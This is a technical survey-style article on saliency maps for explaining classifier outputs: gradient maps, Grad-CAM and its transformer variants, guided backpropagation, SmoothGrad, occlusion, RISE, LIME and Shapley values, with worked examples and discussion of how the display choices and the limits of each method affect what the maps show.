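# Saliency maps as explanations of model outputs, and their limits when people work with machines

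## What a saliency map is and what it is meant to explain

A saliency map uses colour to show how strongly each part of an input, usually a photograph, influenced one output of a trained machine-learning model. Researchers make these maps because modern image classifiers have millions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and nobody can tell why a classifier made a decision just by looking at its parameters.

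Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give an example that many later writers have followed. They took a photograph of a cat and a dog and drew a map for the class "tiger cat", in which the cat is red and the dog is not. Red marks the parts of the photograph that, by Grad-CAM's measure of influence, raised the model's score for "tiger cat". It does not mean that the label is right or that the model has found the outline of an animal. It also does not show which feature of the region counted, such as the stripes or the ears. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their map is too coarse to make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" for this particular animal. The dog can still matter for other classes, since a second map for "boxer", made from the same photograph and model, highlights the dog.

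### The model, its scores and the gradient

In *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*, Akhtar (2023) describes a classifier as a function that takes an image and returns a list of K numbers, one for each class. The image is a grid of numbers with a height, a width and usually three colour channels. The target score is the number in the list that the map explains, which in the example is the number for "tiger cat".

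Most classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the scores before softmax, since the probability of "cat" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. A visualization based on the probability may therefore partly reflect features of other classes, such as dogs. Grad-CAM also starts from the score before softmax. The target need not be a class. Selvaraju and colleagues also used Grad-CAM to draw maps for the words of an image caption and for answers to questions about an image.

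Many methods rely on the gradient, which gives, for each number in the input, the rate at which the target score changes when that number changes slightly. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a simple model in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. Close to any one image, a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights.

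The networks in these early papers are convolutional, meaning they pass the same small filters over every position of the image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where its pattern occurs. Later layers produce coarser maps and respond to larger things, such as parts of objects. Grad-CAM takes its scores from the last convolutional layer, where the maps are only 14 by 14 cells in two of the standard networks of the time.

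When the input is text, its parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a list of numbers. The map colours tokens instead of pixels, and the target may be the score for a label or for the next word.

### Explanations added after training

A saliency map of this kind is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that it is computed for an existing model without changing it. In Akhtar's notation, the method is a second function that takes the model and an image and returns one weight per pixel. The map is also a local explanation, because it concerns one output for one input. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Computing and evaluating saliency maps for image classification*, contrast this with global explanations, which describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset and which they consider more suitable for an audit by model experts. A reader may infer a general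 pattern in the model's behaviour from a hundred maps of cats, but no single map shows that pattern.

The alternative is to build a model that people can follow in the first place. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, reserve "interpretability" for this property of a model and use "explainability" for what a separate method does for a user. A concept bottleneck model, for example, is built to be interpretable. It first predicts concepts that people have named and then computes its final output from them. The distinction between the two approaches is blurry. Akhtar treats explainability as a matter of degree and notes that models designed to be explainable may still need post-hoc tools or a human specialist before anyone understands a prediction.

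The distinction matters because a post-hoc explanation can be wrong about its model. Hatherley et al. (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, a paper on AI in medicine, hold that such explanations only ever approximate the model's computations. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's stronger view that they are inherently unfaithful. But a map can also show an exact property of the model, such as its gradient at that image. It is then an open question whether the gradient is a good measure of importance, as readers of the map assume.

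### Three meanings of saliency and attention

The term "saliency map" is older than its use for explaining classifiers. *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) uses it for a map of how conspicuous each place in a scene is. The paper's program, modelled on the early visual system of primates, compares each spot with its surroundings at several scales. This gives 42 feature maps: six for brightness, 12 for colour and 24 for edge orientation. The program merges them into one map, moves its "focus of attention" to the highest point, suppresses that point and goes on to the next. In one photograph it goes first to an orange telephone box. The map depends only on the image, and there is no classifier output for it to explain.

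Itti and colleagues found richer visual detail at the locations their program selected than in the image on average. Other researchers had found the same for the places people look, but Itti and colleagues wrote that this did not necessarily show a similarity with eye fixations. Later saliency models are built to predict where people look. According to *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability* (2023), the value at a pixel in these models is the probability that a person looks there, and researchers score the model against recorded eye movements.

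No such recording exists for attribution scores, the numbers that a method gives to parts of the input for their influence on a target score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) state in *SmoothGrad* that there is no ground truth against which to measure their maps, so they judge them by eye. Human gaze cannot serve as the ground truth. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass under them, a correct attribution map highlights the grass, even if few people look at it. The shared name makes this confusion easy, and other names do not remove it. Akhtar finds "saliency map", "attribution map", "relevance scores" and "importance map" in use for the same thing.

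Saliency maps can also be made from attention weights, which are already part of the computation that produces a transformer's output. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer that processes images cuts each image into patches and treats them as tokens. In each layer, every token collects information from the others, and the attention weights set how much it takes from each. A transformer has a great many of these weights across many layers, so it is unclear which ones to show. Gomez and Mouchère describe one proposal, which is to show how much a special classification token takes from each patch in the last layer. The map then has one value per patch, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 gives a map of 14 by 14, no finer than Grad-CAM's.

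Such an attention map looks just like a saliency map, and Gomez and Mouchère use the same name for both. But the attention weights are not specific to a class. The photograph of the cat and the dog has the same weights whether the question is about "tiger cat" or "boxer". They also give only the proportions in which a token mixes information, not what later steps do with the mixture. An attention map can therefore be a candidate explanation, but it does not measure influence on a target score the way an attribution score is supposed to.

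### From scores to colours

An attribution method produces numbers, and a person has to decide how to display them. Smilkov and colleagues call this step "surprisingly nuanced" and found that it can greatly affect the impression a map makes.

Gradient methods give three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but a saliency map shows only one. Simonyan and colleagues use the largest absolute value. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) adds up the absolute values instead. The choice can change which pixels rank higher. For example, a pixel with values 0.9, 0 and 0 ranks above one with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 under the first rule but below it under the second.

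The sign of a pixel's gradient shows whether making that pixel brighter would raise the score (positive) or lower it (negative). Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps of ordinary photographs by dropping the sign. They plausibly explain that the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, even though both are balls. They consider the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard collection. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps both with absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative importance. The two versions can mark different regions as important, and *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found notable disparities between them on the same inputs. It tested whether maps recover a trigger planted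 in the image, and the three gradient-based methods consistently did better with absolute values.

The next step is scaling, which can greatly change how the map looks. Suppose four pixels score +2, −2, +0.1 and +100. Taking absolute values makes the first two identical. Dividing by the largest score then gives 0.02, 0.02, 0.001 and 1, so one pixel is bright and the other three look black. Capping every score at 2 before dividing gives 1, 1, 0.05 and 1, so three pixels are equally bright. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest. They cap scores at the 99th percentile and warn that without the cap a map may be almost entirely black.

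Scaling each map to the range from 0 to 1 also discards its overall strength. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) does this, after taking absolute values, to compare methods whose scores have very different sizes. That is reasonable for comparing where the scores lie, but a reader who sees two such maps side by side cannot tell whether the brightest red marks a strong influence in one and a negligible influence in the other.

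Smoothing makes maps easier to look at. SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image and averages their maps, which changes the scores themselves. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the result as much clearer but slightly less precise about the particular image. Other researchers blur the finished map. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes absolute values, blurs with a 4 mm filter, scales to the 99th percentile and then hides everything below a threshold. It tries thresholds at the 80th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and also no threshold. Taking absolute values removes the sign, which the paper doesn't need because its reference regions mark only where relevant signal is present. A doctor would need the sign to know whether a region counted for or against a diagnosis. Grad-CAM maps also look smooth, but only because software stretches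 their 14 by 14 grid to the size of the photograph.

Some methods also multiply each pixel's score by the pixel's value. This sharpens the map, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even where the scores have no edge. If black has the value zero, the map can't highlight a black ball, however much the classifier depends on it.

Finally, the colours in a saliency map have no fixed meaning. In the figure that contains the tiger cat, red marks evidence for the class in some panels and blue marks it in others. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, measured how the form of display affects viewers. They divided 90 people into three equal groups, and each group saw Grad-CAM maps in one form, either as masks (each pixel on or off), contour lines or heatmaps. In each of 60 trials, participants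 saw nine versions of one map, with different cut-offs or colour ranges, and picked those that captured the object in the photograph. People accepted more versions when the map overlapped more with the object, and this increase was nearly twice as steep for contours and heatmaps as for masks. For one map of a polar bear, a participant who saw heatmaps accepted six of the nine versions, while one who saw masks accepted three, although the underlying scores were identical. The form of display had a significant effect only in combination with the degree of overlap, and participants judged the fit between map and object, not the model.

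### Claimed uses, and two claims to test

According to Selvaraju and colleagues, the purpose of an explanation depends on how good the model is. When a model is weaker than people, explanations should help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good, they should help users decide when to trust it, and when it is better, they should help people learn from it. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, lists more practical uses: validating a system, debugging it, reducing bias, establishing trust and meeting legal requirements. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, describes the hope that a person who knows which features drove a classification can stay in charge, and that the person and the model will do better together.

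These uses require different information. A developer hunting for a bug wants to know what the model computed, even if it is absurd. A patient who asks for a justification wants to know whether the decision was a good one, and a map of influence is not enough to determine that. Hatherley et al. argue more generally that explanations and justifications overlap but are far from identical.

One common claim is that saliency maps need an expert to interpret them. The survey of user preferences makes a weaker claim, that non-experts can use the maps but an AI expert has to oversee this, because noise or small changes in the input can make the maps unstable. Selvaraju and colleagues, however, report that their maps helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one. "Expert" is also ambiguous. It could mean a radiologist who knows what a tumour looks like or an engineer who knows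 what a gradient is, and the claim may be true for one kind of knowledge but not the other.

The other claim is that maps work poorly where people and machines interact. A map is normally static, so the user cannot question or change it. People often want to ask a contrastive question, "why this and not that?", and *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2020), a study of how robots can explain their actions, leaves such questions from users to future work. Maps can partly answer them. Smilkov and colleagues subtract the map for one class from the map for another and colour the difference, though somebody has to choose the two classes beforehand. Subtraction does not address a limit Müller identifies, which is that a map can show users where the relevant part of the image is, but not what the model does with it.

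## Influence as sensitivity: gradients and class activation maps

One way to define a pixel's influence is by sensitivity, or how much the target score changes when the pixel changes slightly. If the gradient at a pixel is 3, raising the pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A pixel with a gradient of zero has no influence in this sense, however prominent it looks in the photograph. The methods in this section all start from gradients, though some alter the gradient so much that the result no longer measures sensitivity.

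### The gradient map

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues used this definition in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), before deep networks became common in image classification. They took the gradient of the probability of a class with respect to each input feature.

One test by Baehrens and colleagues used 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements, and a classifier that separated the species *versicolor* from two others. Petal size mattered for both of the other species, but in opposite directions, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones. A ranking of features over the whole dataset would show only that petal size is important. The classifier output only a label, which jumps from one value to another and so has no useful gradient. Baehrens and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth approximation of the classifier and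 took its gradients instead. Deep networks don't need this step, since their training already relies on gradients.

Simonyan and colleagues applied a similar technique to deep image classifiers. In symbols, the weighted sum from which they start is

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image written as one long list of numbers, $w_c$ holds one weight for each number and $b_c$ is a constant. Changing one number by a small amount $\delta$ changes the score by its weight times $\delta$, whatever the image. A deep network has no fixed weights, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion supplies them:

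$$S_c(I) \approx S_c(I_0) + w^T (I - I_0), \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights are now the gradient at $I_0$, so they differ from image to image. The saliency map shows their size at each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes them all. Training uses the same procedure, backpropagation, to work out how each parameter affects the error, but here it continues back to the pixels. The approximation holds only near $I_0$, so the map shows how strongly small changes to the photograph would affect the score, but not what would happen if the cat disappeared.

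Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object. To test this, they entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background. A program then used colour to extend both regions, because a map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object. With five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning method failed on 29.9%, but unlike theirs, it had been trained on marked object locations. The sensitive pixels therefore often lie on the object, but the colour step makes it hard to tell how much the gradient contributed to the result.

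### Gradient times input, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad

A gradient gives the effect of a change, which is different from what the pixel contributes as it stands. Take a weighted sum in which one pixel has weight 5 and value 0.01 and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. The gradient map ranks the first pixel higher, although it adds only 0.05 to the score and the second adds 0.9. Gradient times input corrects this by multiplying the two numbers:

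$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Smilkov and colleagues consider multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient sensible for a weighted sum, where the product $R_i$ is exactly the pixel's contribution. In a deep network, the products need not add up to the score. The method also uses zero as the baseline for every pixel, so a black object can vanish from the map.

Guided backpropagation reduces clutter from negative gradients. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) to visualise the features of a network they had built without the usual pooling layers. They started from DeconvNet, an earlier method for tracing a feature back to the image. Simonyan and colleagues had shown that DeconvNet is the same as computing a gradient except at the ReLUs, which are units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise.

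The three methods differ in what they do when the signal travelling backwards reaches a ReLU. Let $z$ be the unit's input during the normal forward computation and $R$ the signal that arrives from the layer above. The ordinary gradient passes $R$ on if $z > 0$, and DeconvNet passes it on if $R > 0$. Guided backpropagation, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, combines the two rules:

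$$R' = R \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Three invented units show the difference:

| Forward input $z$ | Signal from above $R$ | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a pixel can then show up in the map only if it has a path to the output along which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. Many more pixels therefore score exactly zero, and the picture looks clean.

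The output of guided backpropagation is no longer the gradient of the score, so it doesn't measure sensitivity. It also depends very little on the class. In the photograph of the cat and the dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "tiger cat" as for "boxer". Smilkov and colleagues found it the weakest of the methods they compared at separating two objects in one image, and they could not explain why. Someone who wants to know why the model chose one class over another learns little from such a map, however sharp it is. The randomisation tests described under faithfulness are a further check on this.

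SmoothGrad is for a different kind of noise. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient itself fluctuates too much to be useful at a single point. They took one photograph and moved it in small steps towards a copy with so little added noise that a person can't see the difference. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel changed greatly. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies:

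$$\frac{M(I + \epsilon_1) + M(I + \epsilon_2) + \dots + M(I + \epsilon_n)}{n}$$

Here $M(I)$ is the gradient map of the image $I$, and each $\epsilon$ is a fresh set of random numbers, one for each number in the image.

If the gradient at some pixel is 3, −2, 4, −1 and 1 in five noisy copies, the average is 1, while a map from a single copy could show a value as low as −2 or as high as 4. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the noise, was 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. They saw little change beyond 50 copies, and a SmoothGrad map made from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

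*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. It argues that the result is approximately the plain gradient map plus a series of terms that contain higher-order derivatives and the noise level. The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because with enough noisy copies of the image, the average is by definition the gradient smoothed over nearby images, and a Taylor series is one way to write out that average. However, the series requires a score with higher derivatives, and the score of a network of convolutions and ReLUs is piecewise linear, so those derivatives are zero within each piece.

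Smilkov and colleagues themselves raise a more serious doubt when they concede that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient map may accurately reflect what the network does. If the network does depend on those pixels, smoothing hides this and makes the map a worse explanation, even though it looks tidier.

### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2016, uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It requires a particular kind of network, one that averages each feature map over all its positions and then computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

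$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

In this formula $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the map, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$. The order of addition makes no difference, so the score can also be written with the sum over feature maps on the inside:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k \Big)$$

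The expression in brackets gives one number per cell, and these numbers form the CAM map. Their average is exactly the class score, which makes the map unusually easy to justify. Most networks don't have this structure, so a developer has to rebuild and retrain them to use CAM. In a comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, VGG-16, a standard network, misclassified 30.4% of the images in its original form and 33.4% when rebuilt for CAM.

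Grad-CAM removes this requirement by using gradients as the weights. It first computes the gradient of the target score with respect to every cell of every feature map, and then averages these gradients within each map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Next it multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero:

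$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

The last step is to enlarge $L^c$ to the size of the photograph. In the kind of network CAM requires, every gradient in feature map $k$ equals $w_k^c / Z$, so the weights of Grad-CAM are proportional to those of CAM. The two maps are therefore the same apart from scale and the removal of negative values.

A small example shows what the steps do. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. Map 1 is 1 at top left, map 2 is 2 at bottom right, and all other cells are 0. The weights are 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum is

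$$0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and after the last step only the 0.5 at top left remains. The bottom right cell counted against the class just as strongly as the top left cell counted for it, but in the finished map it looks the same as the two cells that had no effect at all.

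Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values to show only what supports the class. They report that without this step, the maps sometimes highlight more than that class and locate objects less well. They also suggest reversing the sign of the gradients to show what counts against the class. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the only value left in the map is 0.5 at bottom right. A reader who sees only the usual map can't tell whether there was any evidence against the class.

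The result is coarse because the last convolutional layer has few cells. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise, since its feature maps respond to parts of objects and still retain position, which the fully connected layers after it lose. Enlarging the grid adds no information. In the 2 by 2 example, it would produce a bright corner that fades towards the middle, but the fading would come from the enlargement rather than the model.

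Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from these layers were much worse at separating classes. They instead suggest Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it pixel by pixel by the guided backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. Grad-CAM restricts the map to the cat, but the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation and so has the weaknesses described above.

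The averaging step also loses information. If the gradient is 2 in one cell of a 2 by 2 feature map, −2 in another and 0 in the other two, the average is 0 and the whole feature map drops out. LayerCAM, a later variant, avoids this by giving every cell its own weight, namely the gradient at that cell if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$L_{ij}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \Big) A_{ij}^k \Big)$$

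The cell with gradient 2 now stays in the map if its feature is active. Because the weights are local, LayerCAM can also use earlier layers with finer grids. The map still shows only support for the class.

### Current use and transformers

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM are both still in use. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) applies both to 11 image classifiers, nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Gradient maps work on transformers unchanged, since the score still has a gradient at every pixel, but Grad-CAM has to be adapted because transformers have no convolutional feature maps.

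The usual way to adapt Grad-CAM to a transformer is to rebuild a grid from the tokens. The software drops the classification token and puts the patch tokens back in the positions their patches had in the image. Each token is a list of numbers. The first numbers of all the tokens form the first "feature map", the second numbers form the second, and so on. The Grad-CAM formulas then apply as before. Cedro and Chlebus take the tokens from a normalisation step in the transformer's last block, which they describe as common practice.

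*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this recipe leaves open. Someone has to choose a layer and one of at least six places within it. The weights can come from the gradients of the patch tokens or from those of the classification token alone. For a standard transformer with 12 layers, these choices give 144 maps, and the raw attention weights of each layer bring the total to 156. Wall and colleagues drew such maps for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps concentrate on the dog, others on its surroundings, and a few highlight nearly everything except the dog.

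In the last layer, maps that rely on the gradients of the patch tokens can come out nearly blank, because the model computes its answer from the classification token only. Once that token has collected information from the patches for the last time, changes to the patch tokens can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are zero. Middle layers often give more plausible maps. Wall and colleagues worry that researchers will choose the map that looks most convincing, intentionally or not, and that readers will have no way of noticing.

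Their literature survey suggests the worry is justified. It found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Of these, 101 cite only methods for convolutional networks, and 26 justify their adaptation or cite earlier work that they follow. Another 17 cite only a software library, and 13 cite nothing on the subject. The search covered a few open-access computer vision, machine learning and engineering venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, for example in medical journals. Still, reporting only that Grad-CAM was used is clearly not enough to identify a map when the model is a transformer.

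Models that combine images and text, which 54 of the 175 papers deal with, add a further choice. The target may be a score for how well a sentence fits a photograph, and the map may be computed for a single word of the sentence. A map for the word "dog" then shows which patches contribute to the match between image and text. This differs from a classifier's map for the class "dog", even if the two maps look alike.

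### Where the score has levelled off

Sensitivity fails as a measure of influence when the score has levelled off. Suppose a model's score for "tiger cat" rises with the amount of striped fur in view until half the coat is visible, and then stays the same. In a photograph of the whole cat, a slight change to any one stripe does not change the score. The gradient is therefore zero at every stripe, so the map shows nothing there, even though removing all the stripes would make the score collapse.

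Baehrens and colleagues noted that their method's explanation becomes a list of zeros wherever the class probability is flat. Probabilities are especially prone to flattening. With two classes, the probability is $P = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the difference between the two scores, and its gradient with respect to $s$ is $P(1-P)$. This is 0.25 when $P$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $P$ is 0.999, so the map fades as the model becomes more certain. Using the score before softmax, as Simonyan and colleagues do, avoids this cause. It doesn't help when units inside the network have levelled off. For example, a ReLU has a gradient of zero whenever its input is negative.

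The modified methods don't reliably solve this problem. Gradient times input is zero wherever the gradient is zero. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise is strong enough to move some copies of the input to where the score still changes. Grad-CAM is unaffected by levelling off in the layers before its feature maps, since it uses their values directly, but levelling off in later layers can reduce its weights to zero.

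The sign of a gradient can also mislead. Baehrens and colleagues describe a support vector machine (a type of classifier) whose output falls back towards zero far from the training examples. For an input well beyond the examples of its class, the gradient then has the wrong sign, so a feature that places the input in the class appears to count against it.

All of these errors arise because a gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes to an input. Integrated gradients and related methods instead estimate a pixel's effect over a larger change, such as from a black image to the photograph.

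## Influence as removal or share: occlusion, surrogate models and Shapley values

Two further definitions of influence involve larger changes to the input. Under the removal definition, a part's influence is how much the target score falls when that part is absent. Under the share definition, a method divides the score among all the parts, and each part's influence is its portion. Both definitions need a baseline input to represent absent parts. For a photograph, the baseline is often a black image.

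A small function shows how far the definitions can disagree:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x_1 - x_2)$$

The output rises with the sum of the two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. The inputs could stand for two patches of the cat's striped fur. In this example, the input to explain is (2, 1), with output 1, and the baseline is (0, 0), with output 0. The gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 0), because the inputs sum to 3 and the function is flat above 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) draws the same function as a small network with one ReLU to show that removing a single input can fail in the same way as the gradient.

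### Removing one part at a time

Occlusion is the most direct form of removal. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. If $I_{\setminus R}$ is the photograph with region $R$ covered, the influence of that region is

$$A_R = S_c(I) - S_c(I_{\setminus R})$$

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier recognised objects or relied on the surroundings. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when a square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not the ball, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

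Occlusion only requires running the model on altered inputs and reading the score, so it works without access to the model's internals. It takes one run per position of the square. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used a square of 64 by 64 pixels that moved 8 pixels at a time, which took 441 runs for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The size of the square affects the result, because a small square may leave enough of the object visible to keep the score up, while a large one can't separate the effects of neighbouring parts.

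In the worked function, removing $x_1$ leaves $f(0, 1) = 1$ and removing $x_2$ leaves $f(2, 0) = 1$, so occlusion gives (0, 0). These scores are accurate, since either input alone is enough to keep the output at 1. But they don't mean that neither input mattered, because removing both lowers the output to 0.

### Random masks and surrogate models

One way round this problem is to hide many combinations of parts. RISE does so with random masks. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 by 7 grid in which each cell is 0 or 1 with equal probability, enlarge it smoothly to a little more than the size of the photograph, crop it at a random offset and multiply the photograph by it. After $N$ such masks, the score of pixel $\lambda$ is

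$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $f(I \odot M_i)$ is the model's score for the photograph under mask $i$, $M_i(\lambda)$ is the visibility of the pixel under that mask, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which places removal methods in a common framework, points out that this is the model's average score when the pixel is visible, apart from the effect of the enlargement.

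RISE scores are average outputs, so an input with no influence does not generally score zero, and only the differences between scores in a map are meaningful. In the worked function, the output is 1 whenever $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, so RISE gives both inputs a score of 1. A third input that the function ignored would still score 0.75, the average output over the four combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

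Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on a photograph of several sheep in which a standard classifier, ResNet50, also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. Like occlusion, RISE needs only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph for one network and 8,000 for ResNet50, and some of the maps were still noisy.

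LIME replaces the average with a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the original one near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide a photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. They make random copies with some superpixels greyed out, run the original model on each copy, and fit a weighted sum to the resulting scores:

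$$\min_w \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

For each copy $z$, the list $z'$ contains a 1 for every superpixel present and a 0 for every grey one. $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original $x$. Copies closer to the original count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly this weight falls with distance. The fit may use at most $K$ superpixels, and the map colours each by its weight in $w$. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 in their photograph examples.

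For text, the parts LIME uses are words. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the class "Atheism".

The choice of $\sigma$ can determine LIME's result. Suppose LIME fits a weighted sum with a constant term to the worked function, using each of the four present-or-absent combinations of its inputs once. If all four copies count equally, the result is (1/2, 1/2). If each removed input divides a copy's weight by four, the result is (0.2, 0.2), and as the weights fall off faster it approaches occlusion's (0, 0). *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty that fitting a LIME explanation itself introduces.

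LIME also works from outputs alone. Using 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest, which is a much simpler model than a deep network. Explaining a deep network's prediction for one photograph took about ten minutes. Today's hardware is faster, but LIME still has to run the model as many times. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum may not fit at all if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. Superpixels also rule out some explanations. They cannot show why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", for example, because the cue is the tint of the whole picture.

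### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. In a saliency map, the members are the parts of the input, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives a convenient description: put the parts in a random order, add them one at a time, and record the change in the score when each arrives. The Shapley value of a part is its average change over all orders, which as a formula is

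$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts. In the worked function there are only two orders. If $x_1$ arrives first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ arrives first, the roles are reversed. The Shapley values are therefore (1/2, 1/2). It makes no difference that $x_1$ is twice as large, because either input is enough on its own.

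Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on these values. They considered explanations that give each part a number and add up the numbers of the parts that are present, a class that includes LIME. Within it, they showed, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions:

- The numbers, plus a base value, add up exactly to the model's score.
- A part that is missing from the input gets zero.
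- If the model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is present, its number does not fall.

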